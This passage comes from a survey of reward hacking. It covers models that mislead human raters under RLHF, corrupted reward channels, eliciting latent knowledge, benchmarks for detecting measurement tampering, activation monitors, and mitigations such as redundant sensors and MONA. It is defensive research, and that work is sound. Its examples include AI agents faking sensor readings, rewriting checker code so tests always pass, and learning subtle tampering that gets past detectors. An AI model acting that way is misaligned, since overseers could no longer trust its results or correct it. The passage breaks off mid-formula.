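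Lang and Forré prove that the designer can use a richer model than the rater's own, provided that it leaves no ambiguity and that a linear map translates its features and beliefs into the rater's. They suggest using the internal activations of a capable AI model, which would supply *λ* after reading the full attempt and *ε* after reading only what the rater saw. If the rater also lacks expertise, *ε* could come from the same model prompted to think like a human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it, and it assumes a solution to the pointers problem, since the network's variables must translate into the rater's concepts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that hand-written belief models do not transfer to the open-ended tasks agents now do.

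A rater's score for one attempt can also depend partly on what the rater believes the agent can do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may drive off the edge if it turns out to be a mediocre driver. In a human study, the researchers used simple prompts to change raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities, and the raters' preferences changed significantly.

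### Experiments with people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. They trained small language models to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and to write programs. The reward for answering questions came from models of human judgments, and the reward for a program was 1 if it passed the two simplest tests. People then judged answers and programs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

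| Task and training reward | Raters' errors before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but raters approved of them more often. The models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests that raters wrote.

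These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and the theorem supports this too. But the figures in the table are poor evidence of how strongly the incentive affects ordinary training.

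A later experiment changed when the feedback was given. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer had it. The shopper gave either immediate feedback, rating the chat as soon as it ended, or hindsight feedback, rating it after deciding whether to buy and learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

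The difference matters because the chatbot can influence what a shopper expects of a television but not its actual resolution. Falsely claiming that the television has 8K resolution will raise the immediate rating and lower the later one. During training, a larger language model played the shopper and simulated the outcomes, so no real person had to make a bad purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do not give the chatbot an incentive to mislead as long as the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper.

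They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They counted the true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, the true utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough gave 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
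|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings just after the chat were almost the same for both chatbots, so they could not have been used to tell which one gave better advice. The first chatbot was worse than no chatbot, since a shopper who bought nothing would have scored 0.

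Hindsight gives the rater stronger evidence, so it helps only if the rater sees the consequence. A shopper who buys a television soon finds out what it can do, but the owner of the cellar could wait a month and still learn nothing about the back corner from the same camera picture. Even in the shop, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have discovered that a chatbot was wrong to tell them nothing was suitable.

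### When the reward signal itself is corrupt

The errors so far arise in a rater's judgment. A reward can also go wrong in a sensor, in a program or on its way to the agent. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe all of these with one model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state *s* has a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*) between 0 and 1, but the agent receives

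*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*)),

where the corruption function *C*ₛ can be different in every state. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1. In the shower, *C*ₛ turns any true reward into 1. Random noise would average out over many visits, but this error stays the same.

They measure an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than a policy that knows the true reward from the start. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

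The proof pairs each world with one in which the true reward is reversed. In one world, the cellar's owner wants a dry floor and the reward signal is accurate. In the other, the owner wants a wet floor and the signal is inverted. The agent receives the same signals in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it keeps the floor dry for 70 hours out of 100, its regret is 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. The two regrets add up to 100 whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is 50 or more, while the worst policy has a regret of 100.

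Some corruptions are more plausible than others, so the researchers next assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They compared an agent that maximizes the reward signal with one that uses the signal only as evidence about the true reward. In some environments, both have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, each agent misses an average of 0.9 points out of a possible 1 per step.

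The result for the second agent is surprising because this agent is not trying to get a false signal. It goes wrong because it learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. Nothing it observes in the kitchen contradicts the reading in the shower, so it concludes that showering is good. This is a worst case, built to show that treating reward as evidence is not enough by itself.

### What feedback from elsewhere adds

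Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback as a remedy, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. Suppose there are only two rooms, a kitchen and a shower, at most one of them corrupts the reward signal, and every reward is 0 or 1. The agent receives 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower.

| Where the agent learns each reward | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
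|---|---|
| Only in the room itself | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| In both rooms, with the same answers | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other pair of rewards would mean that both rooms were corrupt.

If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state when it receives evaluations of it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states. With *q* = 2, five evaluations are enough, because at least three must be right, and three is a majority. The researchers also prove that under these conditions, the average regret of the agent that treats reward as evidence falls to zero over time.

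Some kinds of feedback fit these conditions better than others. A person in a laboratory can evaluate a situation that the robot met somewhere else, and stories can describe events in almost any place. Watching a person act mostly provides information about situations that can be reached quickly from the present one. In decoupled approval, a training method based on the same idea, the agent receives ratings of actions other than the one it has just taken.

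The vote depends on the assumption that errors come from the agent's location, not from what the rater is judging. That assumption is reasonable for errors caused by a short circuit in a shower. But if the raters all overlook water behind the shelves, they will make the same mistake wherever the agent asks from.

For agents without such feedback, the researchers suggest *quantilization*. The agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of seeking the state with the highest observed reward, which may be high because it is corrupt. If at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt, and high rewards are as common as they assume, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the average regret is at most about 0.06. An agent that always sought the highest observed reward could settle in a corrupt state even if it were the only one. The guarantee is much weaker in environments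 where the agent has to keep moving to get its reward.

### Reward as evidence about a hidden quantity

In both the rater models and the corruption model, feedback is evidence about a reward that the agent never observes directly. In a talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) extends this idea to people and other animals. On his view, biological reward signals, such as the response to sweet food, are evidence about a latent quantity he calls *basic value*, which the mind estimates and tries to obtain.

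De Font-Reaulx compares reward to perception. A signal on the retina updates a representation of depth, not of the retina, and a reward signal similarly updates an estimate of value, not of the signal itself. An artificially produced reward is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. He concludes that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence of value would not tamper with its reward signal, since it would only be giving itself misleading evidence.

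In the formal version, a hidden parameter *θ* determines the basic value of each step. The agent starts with a probability for every possible *θ* and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each observation. It then chooses actions by their average value over the remaining possibilities.

De Font-Reaulx gives conditions under which the estimates of two kinds of agent converge on the truth. The Bayesian agent needs a correctly specified model and evidence that is not systematically misleading. A simpler agent can use temporal-difference learning, which moves each value estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. Under standard assumptions, an unbiased signal is enough for this agent, meaning that in every situation the signal's average equals the basic value of that step. His example of a failure is an agent whose basic value is healthy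 eating but whose signal responds to sugar, so that more meals make it more certain of the wrong answer.

Unbiased feedback is sufficient but not always necessary. A rater who gets one verdict in five wrong at random will give dry floors an average of 0.8 and wet floors an average of 0.2. Both averages are biased, but an agent that maximizes them still prefers dry floors in the right proportions. The owner's original program, however, gives a reward of 1 every time the water is behind the shelves, so averaging can't correct the error.

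### Learning the link along with the target

To use reward as evidence about a hidden quantity, an agent must know how the reward depends on that quantity. It often can't learn this from the same feedback.

Suppose the cellar's agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses. In the first, the owner wants the whole floor dry but judges it from the picture. In the second, the owner cares only about the front of the floor. Both predict that the owner will approve whenever the picture shows a dry floor, so the agent cannot tell them apart from experience, as with Cohen's distal and proximal models. After 1,000 approvals, each hypothesis still has a probability of 0.5.

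In comparisons, reversing the signs of both *β* and the returns leaves the choice probability σ(*β*(*G* − *G*′)) unchanged. Someone who wants dry floors and usually picks the attempt they prefer therefore makes the same choices as someone who wants wet floors and usually picks the attempt they like less. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that nobody can learn both a person's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions. Assuming that people usually choose what they want removes this ambiguity, but it does not determine which parts of the floor they overlooked.

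Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which watching a person act does not help either. An agent sees the person apparently trying to stay in one place and succeeding half the time. Either the person wants to stay and has imperfect control, or the agent's sensors misread the person's actions there and the person is trying to leave, again succeeding half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that considers sensor faults unlikely will choose the first and stay there forever, which is the worst outcome if the second is true.

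An agent that treats reward as evidence about its target has no motive to corrupt the signal, but it can still be wrong about what the signal means. Preventing that error requires observations whose link to the target the designer knows on other grounds. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap ratings based on partial observations with expensive ones based on full observations.

Whether hiding errors still earns more reward than honest work depends on how the designer combines inspections with the rater's scores. In the log example, suppose an inspector examines the computer itself after a random 10 percent of runs and records 1 for success or 0 for failure. If this verdict replaces the rater's score in those runs, hiding errors still averages 0.84 and honest work only about 0.55. The designer can instead add ten times the difference between the verdict and the rater's score, to account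 for the uninspected runs. A hidden failure that the inspector finds then scores 0.9 + 10 × (0 − 0.9) = −8.1, and an inspected success with a clean log scores 0.9 + 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.9. The averages become 0.60 for honest work and 0.30 for hiding errors, which are the true success rates.

This makes the signal unbiased without any model of the rater's beliefs. But it also makes the scores much noisier, so training needs more runs. The inspector's verdicts must be accurate, and the agent must not be able to predict which runs the inspector will examine or to change what the inspector finds.

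## Finding out whether the sensors were tampered with

An owner who cannot inspect the cellar might get the missing information from the AI system. A model that predicts what a camera will show after someone covers its lens seems to need some internal representation of the cover. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, named the problem of extracting such information *eliciting latent knowledge*.

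### A diamond and two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that holds a diamond, a camera, and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate. An AI system runs it in three steps:

1. A *predictor* takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera would record next.
2. A second model, trained on people's judgments, rates how good that footage would look to them.
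3. A search tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best rating.

The search may find a plan in which someone swaps the diamond for a fake. The predicted footage is accurate and people like it, but the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases they fully understand, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in cases they do not understand.

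This training could produce two very different reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the concepts people use. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond occupies any point inside the vault. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

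| What happens | Footage | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no | yes |
| A thief takes it and hangs a crooked photograph over the lens | crooked photograph | no | no | yes |
| A thief swaps in a convincing fake between two frames | diamond | no | yes | no |

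The two reporters agree on every case in the training data, so they have the same training loss. But mistakes in the labels make training favor the simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and a fake fools them in 20, the translator disagrees with 20 labels while the simulator matches all of them.

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible situation in which it produces the simulator. A penalty on complexity might rule out the simulator, since a model of a person is complicated. But if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, translation could be even more complicated. The labels could also come from the vault's operator, who knows about tricks that the viewers miss. That would rule out a simulator of the viewers, but not a simulator of the operator, who would also miss some tricks. These counterexamples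 show that the training could fail, but not how often it would.

### Two causes of the same picture

A direct translator needs a map from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which raises the pointers problem again. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way around it. Footage of an undisturbed diamond has a specific pattern in which several cameras show the same object from different angles and the object stays the same over time. In a set of cases without tampering, some mechanism inside the predictor produces this pattern. For a new plan, the owner checks only whether the same mechanism produces it.

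Normally the picture is stable because light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. After a swap, it is stable because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. To detect this difference, the owner would only need a way to tell that the usual explanation no longer applies, not a variable for "diamond". Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for unusual processing. A record flood would be an unusual input for the cellar's agent, but if the pump kept up, the floor would look dry for the usual reason.

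Nobody yet has an adequate definition of "explanation" for this purpose, and the Alignment Research Center thought there was a good chance that finding explanations in a large model would be impossible. Two mechanisms might also differ without any efficient way to tell which one is at work. The center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers.

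If *n* is prime, then *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, for every whole number *a*. Most composite numbers fail this test, known as Fermat's test, for most values of *a*. But a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 560 is a multiple of 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1.

Someone who picks numbers at random will rarely pick a Carmichael number. But if they search for a multiple of 3 above 3 that passes the test for every *a*, every number they find will be a Carmichael number, because no prime meets those conditions. Similarly, a planner that searches for good-looking footage can end up with faked footage when protecting the diamond is hard and faking the picture is easy.

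A stronger test, named after Rabin and Miller, examines intermediate steps. With *a* = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, as they could for a prime. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, which leaves 1. For a prime, only the remainders 1 and −1 have squares that leave 1, so 561 cannot be prime.

This is encouraging because the calculation contained the difference. But people used Fermat's test for centuries before they found the stronger tests in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive those automatically from Fermat's. Training might likewise produce a predictor that forecasts tampered footage accurately, even though no person or training procedure can find a test that distinguishes it from genuine footage. In that case, the designer could not train an honest reporter however well they rewarded honesty, and studying the predictor's internals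 would not help either.

The post's author knows of no case where two mechanisms are clearly distinct but no efficient test can tell them apart, yet puts only about a 20 percent chance on a general theorem that would rule out sensor tampering. If there is no such theorem, one remaining hope is that an agent can tamper with well-protected sensors only by trying to. The part of the system that proposes actions might then have to distinguish tampering from honest work, even if the predictor does not.

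### What the 2026 impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument about the two reporters into theorems, using causal influence diagrams. Their main definitions are these:

- A variable is *latent* for someone who does not observe it directly. What matters here is what is latent for the developers.
- An *agent* is a rule that gives a policy for every way the environment's probabilities might shift. It is *robustly capable* if each of those policies is optimal.
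- An answer is *truthful* if it is the true value of the variable, and *honest* if it is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable.
- A *training strategy* consists of an objective computed from what the developers observe, a way of choosing training cases, and an algorithm that returns a trained agent.

Honest answers can be false. For example, a football referee relying on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes honestly make a wrong call. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truth coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer, so developers could make such an agent honest by rewarding true answers if they could always recognize them.

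Evaluators cannot find out whether the sensors were tampered with, so they give a point whenever the answer matches their best guess. An *evaluation simulator*, the general version of the human simulator, always gives the answer the evaluator believes.

Under the first negative theorem, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable when the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, an owner who always judges the floor dry when there is water behind the shelves makes a learnable mistake. Misreading one hour in ten at random is not learnable, because the true answer is still the one most likely to match the owner's verdict.

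The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator's answer. In training, the same policies are optimal for both. An agent that pursues the second goal therefore does perfectly in training but repeats the evaluator's mistake in the situation outside it.

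The theorem proves less than its title suggests. A strategy is defined as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either, so the conclusion follows almost immediately once the simulator is among the optimal agents. The theorem gives no probability and is compatible with a training method that produces honest agents 99 times out of 100. It does rule out a guarantee of honesty based only on good behavior in training, however accurate the labels are. A developer can avoid this result by dropping one of the theorem's assumptions.

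| Assumption | A way to drop it |
|---|---|
| The feedback depends only on the agent's behavior | Use the model's activations to give feedback or to choose between models |
| Training is indifferent between agents that do equally well | Find a penalty, architecture or starting model that favors honest agents |
| The evaluator would be wrong somewhere outside training | Give the evaluator an instrument that observes the variable directly |
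| Only certainty counts as success | Accept a high probability, and estimate it on models whose hidden knowledge is known |

Friedl and colleagues suggest work on feedback from interpretability and on test models with hidden knowledge. Dropping some of their other assumptions makes the problem harder. They assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so no one has to translate between two models. The first negative theorem also assumes that an answer affects only its own reward, so it does not cover an agent whose answer about the cellar decides whether the owner calls a plumber.

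### Several sensors and a trusted sample

Tampering has features that hidden knowledge in general lacks. For example, an agent that tries to fool three sensors may fool only two, leaving readings that contradict each other. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets to test whether a detector can use such features.

In each dataset, a language model reads a description of a situation and learns to predict several yes-or-no measurements. The measurements always match the truth in the *trusted* cases but may not in the *untrusted* cases, where the true labels are hidden from the detection methods. When every measurement is positive, the case is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad.

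| Dataset | Hidden question | Measurements | Training cases | Trusted | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a short program leave the diamond in a list? | greatest shine, greatest hardness, printed contents | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 20% | 8% |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | 3,825 | 11% | 13% |
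| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | three features of a rewritten version | 5,313 | 25% | 2% |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% |

In one fake positive from the vault, the program replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and rewrites the functions that report the object's shine and the vault's contents. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "truth" for the stories, so those labels are a model's judgments.

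Roger and colleagues compared two simple baselines with five more elaborate methods. The first baseline trains a model on the trusted cases alone and hopes that it learns the outcome rather than the measurements. The second trains it to predict the measurements in all cases, and hopes that it is less confident about fake positives. The other methods are:

- *Probing on trusted cases.* Freeze the model that predicts the measurements, and train a linear probe on its activations using only trusted cases.
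- *Probing for evidence of tampering.* Train the probe to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones with contradictory measurements. The hope is that complete tampering resembles failed tampering.
- *Dirtiness probing.* Train the probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. Real positives count as untrusted here too, so this works only if fake ones look stranger.
- *Probing after concept erasure.* Remove from the activations the direction that indicates "all measurements positive", since real and fake positives share it. Then train a probe on trusted cases using what remains.
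- *Exclusion fine-tuning.* Train the whole model to predict each measurement in every case, but leave untrusted all-positive cases out of the training for the combined "all positive" output. That output then gets no practice at recognizing tampering as success.

The score is the AUROC for distinguishing real positives from fake ones, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a model trained with the hidden labels.

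| Dataset | Compared with the baselines | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four methods clearly better, including evidence of tampering (0.93), dirtiness (0.91) and exclusion fine-tuning (0.89) | Fairly close |
| Generated stories | Evidence of tampering best, then dirtiness and concept erasure; exclusion fine-tuning poor | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Evidence of tampering and dirtiness better | Well below |
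| Function correctness | No method better | Far below |

The paper describes the best methods' results on the vault inconsistently, once as almost matching the ceiling and once as not coming close. On the stories, some detectors trained on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the fakes higher than the real cases.

The methods may have failed on function correctness because a program with an ordinary bug passes some tests and fails others, so contradictory results there are not a sign of tampering. The model also predicted test results poorly, so it may have had little information for a probe to find. There are also reasons to be cautious about the success on the vault. Replacing the code's keywords and common words with random letters hardly changed the scores, which suggests that the methods relied on patterns specific to those generated programs. And exclusion fine-tuning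 did no worse, at 0.90, without the part that was supposed to separate the outcome from the tampering.

Contradictory readings help less when the agent becomes very good at fooling the sensors. Suppose the cellar floor is wet and the agent tries to fool the float, the camera and the moisture strip, succeeding with each independently 80 percent of the time. It fools all three in 51 percent of attempts and only one or two in 48 percent, so the owner gets almost one contradictory case for every fake positive. If its success rate with each sensor rises to 99 percent, it fools all three in 97 percent of attempts and leaves a contradiction in only 3 percent.

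### Later tests of detectors

Other researchers have tested detectors on "quirky" models, which make systematic errors only when the prompt contains the name Bob. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, linear probes on the middle layers usually recover the right answer even when the model's output is wrong. This agrees with Laubrock's finding that a model can represent a fact without using it in its answer. Detecting the switch to unusual behavior has been less reliable. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of activations and scoring rules. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the technique may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways to evaluate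 them.

The 2026 benchmarks cover reward hacking more broadly. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from eleven datasets. Its tampering category covers models that rewrite the code that scores them, for example by replacing a checking function with one that always passes. A detector can find that edit in the text, so a good score would not show that it can detect a hidden condition of the world. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gets reliable labels by building known exploits into text games, so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used one.

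*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for reward hacking in a model's activations, using three small models fine-tuned on varying amounts of reward-hacking data. For the models trained on such data, the monitor's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. But GPT-4o produced the labels treated as correct by reading the answers, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o and cannot show that the monitor catches anything GPT-4o would miss.

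Timing also matters when a detector monitors a training run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether detectors could identify when hacking began in six runs. General-purpose coding agents often noticed the hacking but misjudged when it began. Some reacted too early to superficial signs, and others reacted only after the shortcut had become dominant.

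### Putting the detector into the reward

A detector can check for tampering before or after the agent acts. None of the methods that Roger and colleagues tested needs the final measurements, so a planner could screen each proposed action and discard the suspicious ones. For training, they suggest having the policy's own network also predict the measurements, turning that network into a detector, and withholding reward from suspicious runs.

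The developer must then choose a threshold without labeled examples of tampering. On the vault data, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the detector's scores for all-positive cases, one for the fakes and one for the real successes. They aimed to let 5 percent of the fakes through, and their two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent. Real tampering may come in several kinds, which would make the curves harder to fit.

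All these results come from fixed datasets, in which no agent was trying to get past the detector. Suppose the cellar's agent works honestly in 90 runs out of 100, tampers crudely in 9 and tampers subtly in 1. Honest work turns all the sensors positive in 80 percent of runs, and tampering does so every time. The detector catches all the crude tampering and none of the subtle tampering, and it wrongly rejects a tenth of the honest successes. A run earns a reward of 1 if all the sensors are positive and the detector accepts it, so the average rewards are 0.72 for honest work, 0 for crude tampering and 1 for subtle tampering. The table applies the earlier reweighting rule, exp(reward/*β*), to these averages.

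| | Before training | No detector, 1/*β* = 5 | No detector, 1/*β* = 20 | Detector, 1/*β* = 5 | Detector, 1/*β* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 90% | 77% | 14% | 95% | 25% |
| Crude tampering | 9% | 21% | 77% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Subtle tampering | 1% | 2% | 9% | 4% | 75% |

The detector works as the owner intended under weak optimization, but under strong optimization the agent tampers in three out of four runs and the detector catches almost none of it. Before training, the same detector caught 90 percent of all tampering. Its false alarms make the problem worse because they lower the reward for honest work but not for the tampering it misses.

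Retraining the detector on new runs would help only if those runs still contain useful evidence. A run with contradictory sensors gets no reward, so training the agent also removes the failed tampering attempts that the best detection method learns from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or developers could train a separate copy of the agent to tamper in a safe environment. They also suggest combining several detectors, which, like the sensors, should miss different things.

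If the detector reads the activations of the policy being trained, training could change those activations so that tampering looks normal to the detector without becoming any rarer. If the detector instead reads a separate, frozen predictor, training can't modify the network being read, but the predictor may lack information about new tricks the policy has learned. In either case, the two-way test for a latent variable would have to be repeated on the trained system.

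An owner can also keep one detector out of the reward and use it only to check the finished agent. Training then doesn't directly optimize the agent against that detector, but discarding agents until one passes still selects for tampering that the detector misses. Suppose 80 percent of training runs produce an agent that tampers, and the detector catches 95 percent of those agents and never raises a false alarm. If the owner retrains until an agent passes, the chance that the accepted agent tampers is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.2), or one in six.

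## Better measurements and training signals that make tampering useless

A designer who cannot read a model's activations can still change what the reward measures and how training uses it. The simplest changes improve the measurement. Others are designed for cases where the agent may still tamper with the measurement, and try to ensure the agent gains nothing from tampering.

### Measure consequences instead of impressions

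People usually rate an AI system's actions before anyone knows how those actions will turn out. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that this limits how good the system can become, because it cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. The paper recommends *grounded rewards*, which come from the environment after the system has acted. For example, a health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A person's report also counts if it describes a consequence, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty. An expert who has only read the recipe would be predicting the taste.

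Since no single signal covers everything a user might want, Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to select and combine signals to suit the user's goal. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, so a little human feedback can direct a large amount of training on measured signals. They expect this feedback to correct many bad rewards before those rewards do much harm, similar to how people change the goals they set for each other when someone games those goals. They accept that this approach does not guarantee perfect alignment.

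Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that an agent can raise measured reward signals in ways nobody wants. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the machine shakes three times a second and the tracker counts each shake as a step, an hour of shaking adds 10,800 steps, while good coaching might persuade the user to walk an extra 2,000 a day.

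The paint shaker is a case of sensor tampering, but in another of Byrnes's examples, the agent forces the user to exercise without end. Those steps are real, so the reward is misspecified and a more accurate tracker would not help. A measured consequence is therefore still a proximal cue, since the step count is evidence of walking, which is in turn evidence of fitness.

Byrnes agrees that developers can fix problems like these today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training again. He expects this to stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle and hide what it is doing. His argument is about future agents that learn almost all their behavior through reinforcement learning. A milder problem already exists, because user satisfaction is another cue and users can only complain about what they notice.

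In a later essay, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues more generally that if a reward depends only on what is visible from outside the agent, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. He expects training on such a reward to produce an agent that avoids getting caught. His point about the penalties is hard to dispute, and it applies to the other measures in this section too. Whether his prediction is right depends on how training shapes an agent's motives, which Turner and Cohen disagree about.

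Grounded rewards also take time to arrive. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs real trials, no matter how good the AI system that designed it is. The agent also has to act before anyone can score the result, whereas a rater who reads its plan can reject it before the agent acts.

### Add sensors that fail for different reasons

Suppose the owner of the cellar has a float, a camera and a moisture strip, and a tampering attempt fools each of them with probability 0.1. If these failures are independent, an attempt fools all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

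Now suppose all three send their readings through one small computer, and an attempt has a 0.05 chance of making that computer replay yesterday's readings. This is a *common-cause failure*, a single event that defeats several sensors at once. If the sensors otherwise fail independently, the chance of fooling all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 0.051, which is 51 times as high as before. A fourth sensor connected to the same computer would lower it only to about 0.050. Securing the computer so that the replay works half as often would lower it to about 0.026. The owner should therefore look for shared parts before buying more sensors.

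The shared cause can also be physical. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes how hard footfalls can saturate a legged robot's accelerometers, making the robot seem faster than it is. A second accelerometer on the same body would probably saturate at the same moments. An optical-flow sensor, which estimates speed from how the ground moves past, instead overestimates speed when it gets too close to the ground. One sensor of each kind is therefore safer than two of the same kind, unless the robot learns a low, stamping gait that triggers both faults.

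The owner also has to decide how many sensors must agree before the agent gets a point. The table assumes that each sensor independently reports water on a dry floor 5 percent of the time.

| The agent gets a point if | Dry floors that pass | Tampering that works, no common cause | Tampering that works, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| one particular sensor reports a dry floor | 95% | 10% | 14.5% |
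| at least two of three do | 99% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| all three do | 86% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree is the strictest rule, but the agent then gets no point for about one dry floor in seven. This cuts the reward for honest work from 0.8 points an hour to about 0.69. If the agent can permanently fool all three sensors after *k* hours of preparation, tampering then earns more reward than honest work over horizons longer than 3.2*k* hours, instead of 5*k*.

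The agent can also try more than once. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 2 percent without the common cause and 65 percent with it. Training will then reinforce whatever worked. Extra sensors don't help with a condition that none of them measures.

### Remove the payoff from tampering that takes several steps

Tampering often begins with steps that earn no reward. An agent that spends ten hours learning to pin the float does so for the reward it will collect afterward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes this motive.

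Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it leads to a higher total of present and future rewards. MONA scores each action only by

immediate reward + approval,

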